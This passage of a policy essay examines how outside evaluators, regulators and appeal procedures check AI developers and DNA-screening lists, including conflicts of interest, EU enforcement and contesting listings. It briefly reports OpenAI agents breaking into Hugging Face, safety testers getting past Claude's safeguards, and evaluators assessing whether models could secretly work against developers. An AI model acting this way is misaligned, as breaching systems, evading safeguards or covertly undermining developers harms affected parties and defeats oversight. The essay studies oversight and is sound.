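Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work. The two companies had already formed a joint business group in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators responded with an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Their case is strong, because Accenture could lose far more from a damaged partnership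 than it earns from the evaluation, so its judgement would be open to doubt even if its staff were honest.

By mid-October, Anthropic had also given access to six researchers from METR, the non-profit that had struggled to score GPT-5.6 Sol. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

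METR, so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, can publish freely. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, but they see less. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A reader who learns that outsiders examined a model therefore needs to know which tier they were in.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR, a non-profit evaluator, will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also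 publish findings. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive AI behaviour, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

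thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators get selected materials for particular projects instead of an employee's general access. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. OpenAI describes them as a first phase, so broader access may follow.

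The rule about employees' statements matters because, between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, an evaluator learns much less if staff think that talking to it could get them fired. The Illinois law protects employees who report a danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to auditors, though an amendment could easily add them.

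Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against the company. He says large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". More fundamentally, bank examiners answer to a regulator that can order changes, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation and its only means of pressure is publicity.

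Even an evaluator that takes no fee can depend on a developer in other ways. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI had given it, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. It analysed the records with a model from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack. A small non-profit could hardly have paid for that much computing itself, and there is no evidence that the gift changed the findings. But an investigator should not have to rely on donations from the company it is investigating, or on a model closely related to those under investigation to analyse the evidence.

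### The European Commission as inspector

The EU gives its officials much more power over general-purpose models than any of the American arrangements do. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model when a developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the AI Act, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and require the developer to give them access to the model, including its source code.

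Alerts from the scientific panel let people outside both the company and the Commission prompt an inquiry, but the Commission selects the panel's members and decides whether to act.

If an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the developer to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could owe 600 million euros, about 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

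Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Developers choose these evaluators, but the AI Office can review and repeat their work. This power is useful even if the office seldom uses it, because evaluators who know the office may check their results have a reason to be careful.

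The Commission could begin using its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them. It also oversees the code and judges whether companies follow it, which is the same problem NIST has with its own DNA list.

### Private bodies that write European standards

The EU relies on private organisations to write the detailed standards for uses that the AI Act calls high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires developers to manage risks, examine their data for bias and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. CEN and CENELEC, European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies, turn these duties into technical standards. A company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the Act.

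The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), arguing that standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making. As at ISO, large companies can spare staff for the meetings more easily than others can. Consumer groups and trade unions can comment on drafts but can't vote on them.

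Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women. Among 10,000 qualified women, it would reject 200 more than it would at the men's rate. A standard that tolerated a gap of two percentage points would permit this, and the people who chose that number would have decided a question about discrimination. Likewise, the Act requires that the risks remaining after a developer has taken precautions be "acceptable", and somebody has to decide how much risk that is.

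Defenders of the system reply that few legislators could specify how to sample test data or calculate an error rate, and that a method written into a statute would soon be out of date. The Commission can also reject a poor standard, and a company may show that it complies in some other way. That last option is of limited use, because following the standard is usually cheaper and safer than inventing an alternative and defending it to a regulator.

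Speed is not a convincing defence so far, because the drafters of the AI standards missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025.

Legislators' lack of technical knowledge justifies letting engineers decide how to measure, but not letting them set the limits. The standards bodies could define how to measure the gap between men and women, and the Commission could then propose the largest gap allowed and explain its choice to Parliament.

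### Government testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test advanced models. Their staff look for dangerous abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and try to get past the models' safeguards. Developers give them access by agreement, often before release.

The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. They compared it with earlier models on biology, cyberattacks and software development, and used publicly known tricks to try to make it answer forbidden questions. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published the results in November, about four weeks after Anthropic had released the model. Many models of the time had the same weakness, so the result did not show that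 Anthropic had been unusually careless. The testers had little authority, because nobody was obliged to act on their findings.

Neither institute can set a pass mark that a model must reach before release. The British institute is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. CAISI can publish guidelines and measurements but cannot license models. An executive order of June 2026 expanded the US government's role by asking developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Apollo's embedded team has four months to examine a few questions at a single company, which suggests that testers can do little in a month.

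While testing is voluntary, giving the institutes a pass mark to enforce could leave them knowing less than they do now. They depend on companies' goodwill for access, and a developer that feared failing might stop cooperating. If a law required developers to submit their models, the institutes could fail one model without losing access to the next.

CAISI's other duties also complicate its role as a checker. When the Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025, it also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An agency with that job might find it awkward to announce that a leading American model was too dangerous to sell. The result would be harder to distort if legislators set the pass mark and the institute only did the measuring.

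### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm that the plant hired itself. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

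The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept hiring their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did, so auditors had wrongly passed at least 52 of every 100 plants. Many of their false readings fell just below the legal limit, which honest mistakes would not explain. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

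This is strong evidence that the old system was corrupt and that the reform worked. It doesn't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers simultaneously changed how auditors were chosen, where their pay came from and how their results were checked. The fixed fee was also higher than the usual market price.

A 2012 study of credit ratings, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s, Moody's already charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors and gave the same bonds lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

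Financial audit offers a more hopeful example. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that American accounting firms were more lenient with struggling clients that also paid them for other services. They suggested that auditors stayed honest because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. AI evaluators also care about their reputations, and many joined non-profits because they worry about the technology. But few outsiders can repeat their work, and it would be hard to win a lawsuit over a missed danger without an agreed standard for what a competent evaluator should have found.

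### Changing who pays and who chooses

The remedy closest to the Gujarat experiment is for a public body to assign the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers. Illinois wouldn't need a new kind of tax for this, because SB 315 already makes large developers share the cost of administering the law. The state could add the auditors' fees to that charge and choose the auditors itself. Developers would still pay, but an auditor would no longer lose its next contract by displeasing them.

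Repeating some of the work is cheaper than paying for two full audits. In an invented example, an auditor makes 50 separate findings about a company, ten of them false. If a second team repeats five at random, the chance that it picks at least one of the false ones is

$$1 - \frac{40 \times 39 \times 38 \times 37 \times 36}{50 \times 49 \times 48 \times 47 \times 46} \approx 69\%$$

Having a second team check the work suits only part of an AI audit. The team could rerun a test of a model's hacking ability fairly easily, but it would be much harder to check a judgement such as whether a company's staff feel free to raise concerns.

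Legislators could also restore the 12-month wait that California dropped, and ban auditors from doing other significant business with the companies they examine. Both rules would shrink an already small group of eligible auditors, because most people who understand advanced models well enough to audit them work for developers or used to.

The shortage of evaluators is also the main practical obstacle to random assignment. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a lottery among a handful of organisations would often select the auditor the company would have picked. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted in Formosa Deportiva's article, says the problem "as always, is money" and asks who will support the evaluators. Governments could start paying for their training and computing now, before the Illinois audits begin in 2028, so that there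 are more evaluators to choose from by then.

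## How can a flag, a listing or a designation be contested?

Screeners, list-keepers and auditors will all make mistakes, and the people harmed by a mistake need somewhere to contest it. Where they should go depends on what they think went wrong.

### Three different complaints

A laboratory that wants to study how Ebola virus enters human cells can order the gene for the virus's surface protein and work with that in cell cultures instead of using the live virus. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* describes this method as non-infectious and widely used. But Ebola is a regulated agent, so a screener will probably flag the order.

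A laboratory whose order for a gene is flagged might complain that the flag was wrong and seek an exception for itself, which the supplier can grant after checking who the customer is and what the work is for. The laboratory might instead argue that the gene should not be on the list at all, because the protein it encodes cannot cause an infection by itself. Only the list-keeper can remove the entry, but removing it would help every laboratory that uses the gene.

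A virologist might complain that something dangerous is missing from the list. This kind of complaint matters most for public safety, but it is the hardest to bring because most appeal procedures are for people who have already lost something. The virologist has lost nothing, and the people an epidemic would kill don't yet know they have grounds to complain.

| Complaint | Who has a reason to bring it | Who can put it right |
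|---|---|---|
| "My order was wrongly flagged" | The customer | The supplier |
| "This item should not be on the list" | Customers, suppliers and screener developers | The list-keeper |
| "Something dangerous was left off" | Scientists, and in principle anybody | The list-keeper |

### What happens to a flagged order

The supplier would ask the Ebola laboratory the questions Gammack describes, about the customer, the institution and the intended use. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the supplier would refuse the order and might contact the FBI. If it shipped the gene, it and the laboratory should both keep a record of the transfer, according to the federal guidance that ASPR summarises.

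The outcome of a challenge depends partly on who is available to answer it. According to *Why implementation gaps*, university biosafety offices commonly have fewer than three full-time professionals, who also deal with chemical safety, animal research and accidents. The article also describes "defensive over-flagging", in which people flag harmless material to protect themselves from liability. A laboratory whose order is flagged this way can take it to another company as a crude form of appeal, but this works equally well for an attacker.

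The November 2026 policy will make it less useful to both. If every approved supplier uses a screener built on NIST's list and algorithm, the second company will probably flag the order just as the first did. Because verified screeners report flags directly to federal authorities, the FBI may have the laboratory's name before the laboratory has answered any questions. The supplier can later clear the order, but that doesn't necessarily remove the report.

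NTI and CITI Program mention no outside appeal for customers, suppliers or screeners in their summaries of the policy. NIST still has to write the reporting procedures and could add one. Until it does, people will have to rely on general law, which treats them unequally. A supplier that HHS leaves off its public list can ask a federal court to review the decision, as can a developer whose screener NIST refuses to verify. When a private company turns a customer away, the customer usually has no government decision to challenge, and businesses are mostly free to decline orders.

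A university threatened with the loss of its funding may be better able to contest the decision. The standard federal rules for excluding grant recipients require the government to give notice and allow 30 days for a reply. NTI mentions exclusions of up to five years but does not say whether those rules would apply.

### Exclusions and appeals under the Select Agent rules

The rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens include a much better process for complaints. A scientist who thinks a weakened strain of a listed agent is safe can send the Federal Select Agent Program a written request with supporting evidence. The program replies in writing and publishes the exclusions it grants. One covers the Sterne strain of anthrax, a livestock vaccine strain that lacks part of the bacterium's usual DNA. If it refuses a request, the scientist can ask it to reconsider and must receive reasons.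 An exclusion ends if somebody restores the strain's ability to cause disease.

A laboratory that loses its registration has 30 days to appeal in writing, and a person who fails the security check has 180 days. For human pathogens, the secretary of HHS decides these appeals, so the department reviews its own work. Anyone who loses the appeal can then go to court.

Federal law lets anyone petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a regulation. The Select Agent list is a regulation, so anyone can ask for a missing agent to be added. The agency must answer, and a court can review a refusal, although judges rarely intervene. The Supreme Court did in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), finding that the Environmental Protection Agency had not given a proper reason for declining to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. It is uncertain whether the right to petition covers NIST's list, because NIST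 may publish it as a technical standard or keep parts of it secret.

The exclusion procedure would need to be adapted for DNA screening. A laboratory can show that it holds the Sterne strain of anthrax rather than a dangerous one, but a screener sees only a fragment of DNA, and most Sterne fragments are identical to those of dangerous strains. Excluding the whole strain would either achieve nothing or exempt much of the anthrax genome from screening, so NIST would have to exclude particular sequences or approve particular users instead.

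### Contesting a systemic-risk designation in the EU

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act lets a developer contest a model's systemic-risk label before it becomes final. A developer whose model reaches the $10^{25}$ limit must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can include evidence that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, which the Commission may accept or reject. The burden of proof is on the developer, which seems right, since it has the model and the test results.

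If the Commission designates a model by its own decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. It must give reasons that are objective, detailed and new since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The developer can also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court.

A developer that the Commission has wrongly designated must wait six months before it can request a reassessment, and it may have replaced the model by then. The wait keeps companies from filing the same request repeatedly, but the Act could waive it for a developer that has found a plain factual error, such as a miscalculation of the model's training compute.

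Outsiders other than the scientific panel have fewer rights. A company that builds on another developer's model can complain that the developer has broken the rules. A member of the public can write to the AI Office but cannot require it to assess a model.

### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

Secret evidence has been an issue longest in the law on terrorist sanctions. In October 2001, a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Al-Qaida. The European Union copied the entry and froze his assets, and nobody told him what the evidence against him was.

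Kadi sued the EU institutions, which argued that they had only carried out a UN decision. In 2008 the European Court of Justice held that they were still responsible for their own act and had violated his rights to defend himself and to have a court review the case. The Commission then sent him a short summary of reasons and kept him on the list. He sued again and won the final judgment in July 2013.

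The 2013 judgment set out how courts should handle secret evidence. A court must check that at least one of the stated reasons is specific and supported by evidence. If an authority says that disclosing the evidence would endanger security, the judges read it and decide whether that is true. They can then look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary of the evidence. If the authority won't show the evidence to the judges, the judges decide the case without it.

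This matters for DNA suppliers because their lists are often copied from someone else's. A European government that took a hazard entry from the Australia Group or NIST would need its own evidence to defend it, because citing the source would not be enough.

The UN had meanwhile created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests to leave the Al-Qaida list. The Ombudsperson spends about four months gathering information from governments and two more in discussion with the petitioner, then makes a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the committee votes to keep the name, or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. Most petitioners have succeeded. Kadi came off the list through this process in October 2012, eleven years after he was added and nine months before his final court victory.

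The office is one person with a small staff, and it depends on governments to share what they know. When the second Ombudsperson left in 2017, the UN took most of a year to replace her. A similar post for DNA should have a deputy.

### WuXi AppTec and a one-sentence reason

WuXi AppTec is a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug companies, including more than 1,000 in the United States. On 8 June 2026, the US Department of Defense added it to the Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies". The department gave a one-sentence reason, saying that a Chinese state body indirectly owned WuXi and that the company was indirectly affiliated with a defence-industry agency and the People's Liberation Army.

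WuXi had tried for almost two years to avoid being listed. It briefed officials in August 2024 and answered their written questions. When it met them again in November 2025, it didn't know that the deputy secretary had already told Congress the company belonged on the list. In February 2026 its name appeared in a draft that the government withdrew about an hour later. WuXi asked for the reasoning and got none. It first saw the 23-page internal report behind the listing after it had sued, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). In its complaint, WuXi AppTec (2026) also argued that it had not received the notice and process the Constitution requires.

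On 7 August, Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the designation while the case continued. He found mistakes in all three reasons.

The ownership claim came from a web page about a Chinese investment fund linked to the state. It listed WuXi at "5.32%", and the department took this to mean that the fund owned 5.32% of the company. In fact 5.32% of the fund's money was in WuXi shares. If a fund worth $F$ puts a fraction $w$ of its money into a company worth $V$, the share of the company it owns is

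$$\frac{wF}{V}$$

WuXi calculated that a 5.32% stake would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, which implies a value of about $16 billion for the whole company. The fund's shares were worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company. Boasberg did not need to adopt these figures, because the error was clear from the department's own sources.

Both claims of affiliation came from a Chinese government table of approved drug studies. The department said that WuXi had received approval for the studies and carried them out in partnership with universities and a military hospital. But the table listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory, and most of the applicants were global drug companies. The University of Michigan was also listed as an applicant, and Boasberg observed that the department's logic would make that university a Chinese military company.

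A careful reader could have caught these errors in an afternoon. The judge applied a very forgiving standard, since courts defer heavily to the government on national security, and he considered only the reasons officials had given at the time. He ruled that the department had not shown that WuXi has military ties, and left open whether it does.

The mistake had already hurt the company's business. Customers had cancelled or paused projects within weeks, and a supplier had stopped shipments. WuXi generally cannot recover such losses because the US government is immune from most claims for damages. This was part of the argument for acting before the trial. The wider damage was limited, at least in the short run. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026) links to a report that revenue rose 38.6% in the first nine months of 2026. But drug projects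 last for years, and the customers who left may not return.

Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the opinion left the department free to list WuXi again "on a justification that accurately describes the evidence". The department removed the company only in November, three months after the injunction, and did so "without prejudice to relisting", according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper.

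WuXi could also have used a formal reconsideration process set out in the listing notice, according to FDA Law Blog's *WuXi AppTec's 1260H Listing Brings the BIOSECURE Act Back to Center Stage* (2026). It sued three days after the listing, which is understandable because officials had listed it hours after its last letter.

A separate list of "biotechnology companies of concern" is due by 18 December 2026, and WuXi could be added to it by a route that does not depend on the military list. This list has a better procedure for contesting a designation. According to the National Law Review, a company named by that route gets notice and a review before the decision is final, and any listed company can ask for removal and must receive an answer within 90 days.

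### The same fault in an AI case

In a similar case, President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth took three actions against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March 2026. They designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The judge's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". The record was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

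The judge called the measures illegal and baseless, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The government's lawyers had argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware. That may be true, but it is a reason to investigate more carefully before acting, and it hardly justifies writing down the reasons afterwards.

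Anthropic's victory was incomplete because the Pentagon had also relied on a different rule, which the company had to challenge in another court. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the appeal (Konnath, *DC Circ. Allows DOD To Ax Anthropic Contracts Amid Review*, 2026). The case was still pending in late August.

Unlike the two companies, a college laboratory whose order is refused can't afford to sue the US government, so in practice it can't use the courts as a last resort.

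### Four conditions for a fair limit

In 1997, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how a health insurer could fairly refuse to pay for a treatment. Reasonable people disagree about how to weigh one patient's needs against another's, so Daniels and Sabin set out four conditions for a fair procedure rather than looking for a principle that everybody would accept.

- Publicity: anyone can find out the decision and the reasons for it.
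- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the question.
- Revision: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can change it in the light of new evidence.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other conditions.

A hazard list also sets limits that reasonable people dispute, so the conditions are a good way to compare the procedures described above.

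| Procedure | Publicity | Relevance | Revision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged order under the November policy | No duty to explain that the summaries mention | NIST's standards, still unwritten | The customer can answer questions | No outside appeal that the summaries mention |
| Select Agent rules | List, criteria and exclusions are public | Criteria in a statute | Exclusions, appeals and petitions | Courts |
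| EU AI Act, Article 52 | The Commission publishes the list of models | Compute, and criteria in an annex | Rebuttal, then reassessment after six months | EU courts |
| Al-Qaida sanctions list | Names and short summaries of reasons | Whether the evidence credibly supports the listing | A petition to the Ombudsperson | Removal by default; EU courts for EU measures |
| Section 1260H list | One sentence for WuXi | Ownership and affiliation, defined by statute | Yearly review and reconsideration | Courts |

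The Select Agent rules handle challenges to a listing best, and they cover the same pathogens that concern NIST. For the Section 1260H list, Congress requires a published justification, a yearly review and a definition of who qualifies, but officials were satisfied with a single careless sentence until a judge reviewed it.

Daniels and Sabin's conditions don't include speed, though the two discuss it elsewhere for urgent medical cases. WuXi's appeal succeeded within 60 days of the listing, but that was too slow to keep its customers. The conditions also suit people who know they have been refused something. They allow for revision in light of new evidence, which can include adding an item to a list, but someone has to bring the evidence and the procedure has to let them submit it.

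Secrecy is a harder problem because the public cannot see the reasons for an entry on a secret list. The best available substitute is probably the European judges' solution of letting someone independent read the secret material and tell the public whether the reasons are sound.

### An appeal route for a secret hazard list

NIST could put such a procedure into the reporting rules it has yet to write. Here is one way it might work for the Ebola laboratory.

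1. Within two working days of a flag, the supplier tells the laboratory in writing that it has held the order, gives the reason in general terms, and explains what evidence would help.
2. The supplier decides within five working days of receiving the answers. If it refuses, it must say so in writing.
3. The laboratory has 30 days to appeal to a reviewer who has security clearance and does not work for NIST, the supplier or the screener's developer. The reviewer reads the relevant entry and the evidence behind it.
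4. Within ten working days, the reviewer upholds the refusal, clears the order, or clears the laboratory to order that sequence in future.
5. If the reviewer thinks the entry itself is wrong, NIST has 60 days to change it or explain in writing why it won't.
6. The reviewer's office publishes the number of appeals, the outcomes and the time each took, and tells the authorities when it has cleared an order they received a report about.

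The UN's rule of removal by default should not apply to DNA orders. If a committee ignores a petition about a businessman, releasing his money is a reasonable penalty for the delay, but a reviewer's missed deadline is no reason to ship Ebola DNA. The late case should go to a second reviewer, and the published figures should show that it was late.

The office would not need many staff. Baum and colleagues estimated that their system would deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. If one customer in ten appealed and each case took three hours, the reviewers would have at most 30 hours of work a day, enough for about five people. NIST's list might flag far more orders, as the screener in Battelle's study did, but suppliers would clear most of those without an appeal.

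The log of outcomes would help NIST as well as customers. If reviewers overturned 40 of 50 refusals involving one gene, the entry for that gene would probably be too broad. A low reversal rate would be less informative, because people with weak evidence or little time may not appeal. The office could correct for this by examining a few unchallenged refusals.

Omissions need a separate process. A scientist who thinks a virus is missing from the list should be able to report it confidentially, even with no order at stake. NIST would acknowledge the report within two days and, if the threat looked credible, add a temporary entry while experts examined it. The entry would lapse after a few weeks unless the experts confirmed it, so that nobody could block a rival's research with a false alarm. The scientist would get a reasoned answer within 60 days and could ask a cleared reviewer to look at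 a refusal.

This right to an answer matters more in biology than in computing. A researcher can threaten to publish a software flaw if the company ignores their warning, but a virologist cannot safely put pressure on NIST in the same way.

### Delay, leaks and probing

Appeals need not slow officials down when a new virus demands quick action, because a hazard entry could take effect before any appeal is heard, as CDC's coronavirus rule took effect at once in 2021. The laboratory with the flagged order would wait during the appeal, but it would be waiting anyway. During an outbreak, the office should put diagnostic laboratories first. *Why implementation gaps* reports that oversight works better when the people who carry it out help to design it, and gives faster routes for urgent diagnostics as an example.

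The risk of leaks is more serious, but a reviewer needs to see only the entry under appeal, and most appeals will concern well-known pathogens. Courts in Britain and Canada already use security-cleared lawyers, who represent a person in closed hearings and may not tell their client what they have read. The client can't correct errors in evidence he never hears, but this is better than having no one represent him at the hearing. For an especially dangerous entry, such as an unpublished pandemic threat, NIST could limit access to two named reviewers.

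The strongest objection is that an attacker could use appeals to learn what is on the list. An attacker already learns something from a refusal and would learn more from a written reason. Suppliers can limit this by describing the reason broadly and capping the number of appeals per customer. Appealing would also be risky for an attacker, who would have to give a verified identity, a laboratory and a purpose to an office that talks to the FBI. The greater danger comes from a respectable scientist with bad intentions, whom the supplier's own questions might not catch either.

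Secret entries create a problem that better wording cannot remove. If the reviewer explains only matches to public pathogens, a laboratory that gets no explanation can infer that it has matched a secret entry. The decoys SecureDNA suggests would make that inference less valuable, but a decoy can delay an honest laboratory's order, and clearing the order might expose the decoy, so a list-keeper should use very few.

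The office should publish only industry-wide totals in the log and give the detailed figures to NIST, because publishing figures for each company would undermine the "strategic ambiguity" that Monrad and colleagues want.

Almost everyone who appeals will be honest. *Why implementation gaps* found no confirmed case, up to October 2025, of anyone using synthetic DNA maliciously. The danger may still be large, since one success could be catastrophic, but almost all the people harmed by the lack of an appeal will have done nothing wrong.

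### Who is liable if harm follows?

The person who makes a weapon is guilty of a crime whatever the supplier did. Whether anyone else is liable depends on whether the check gave a warning.

Suppose a supplier shipped a flagged order without asking questions, and a criminal used it to harm people. In most American states the victims could sue the supplier for negligence. The supplier might answer that the criminal caused the harm, but that defence is weak when the check was meant to stop such criminals. The victims would have a much harder case if the supplier had investigated properly and a skilled liar had deceived it.

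An AI developer that finds its model has crossed a capability threshold is in a similar position. OpenAI could hardly claim that a cyberattack by GPT-6 Astra was unforeseeable after rating the model Critical. A court would ask whether its safeguards were reasonable. Victims have no general right to sue under California's SB 53, so they would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. In the EU, a new directive on defective products covers software sold from 9 December 2026. Victims won't have to prove negligence, and if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court will presume it was defective.

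A finding that a model crossed the threshold is evidence against its developer, so a cautious company lawyer might prefer a higher threshold or a less thorough test. Courts can reduce this incentive by treating a failure to look for a danger as seriously as a failure to guard against one.

If the screener raised no flag because the virus was not on NIST's list, the supplier still did everything the policy required. Following a government standard isn't a complete defence in most states, but it is strong evidence of reasonable care. Suppliers could not have blamed the list so easily under the functional standard that Ram described, but the November policy moves responsibility for such a miss to NIST.

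NIST would probably owe the victims nothing, because the US government accepts liability for many kinds of negligence by its employees but not for policy judgements, and deciding which viruses to list is very likely a policy judgement. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let the family of a child who had caught polio from a vaccine sue the government, because they alleged that officials had licensed the product without the test data their own rules required. The victims could make the same argument only if NIST had broken a specific duty, for example if a regulation obliged it to examine every reported threat within 60 days and an official left a warning unread.

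People harmed by an omission could therefore find that nobody has to compensate them. A fund would help in smaller cases. American vaccine makers pay a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against, and the money compensates people with certain injuries without requiring them to prove fault. DNA suppliers could pay a similar charge on each order. The fund could cover a local outbreak but nothing on the scale of COVID-19, and it would not by itself improve the list, because suppliers would pay the same whether or not NIST had been careful.
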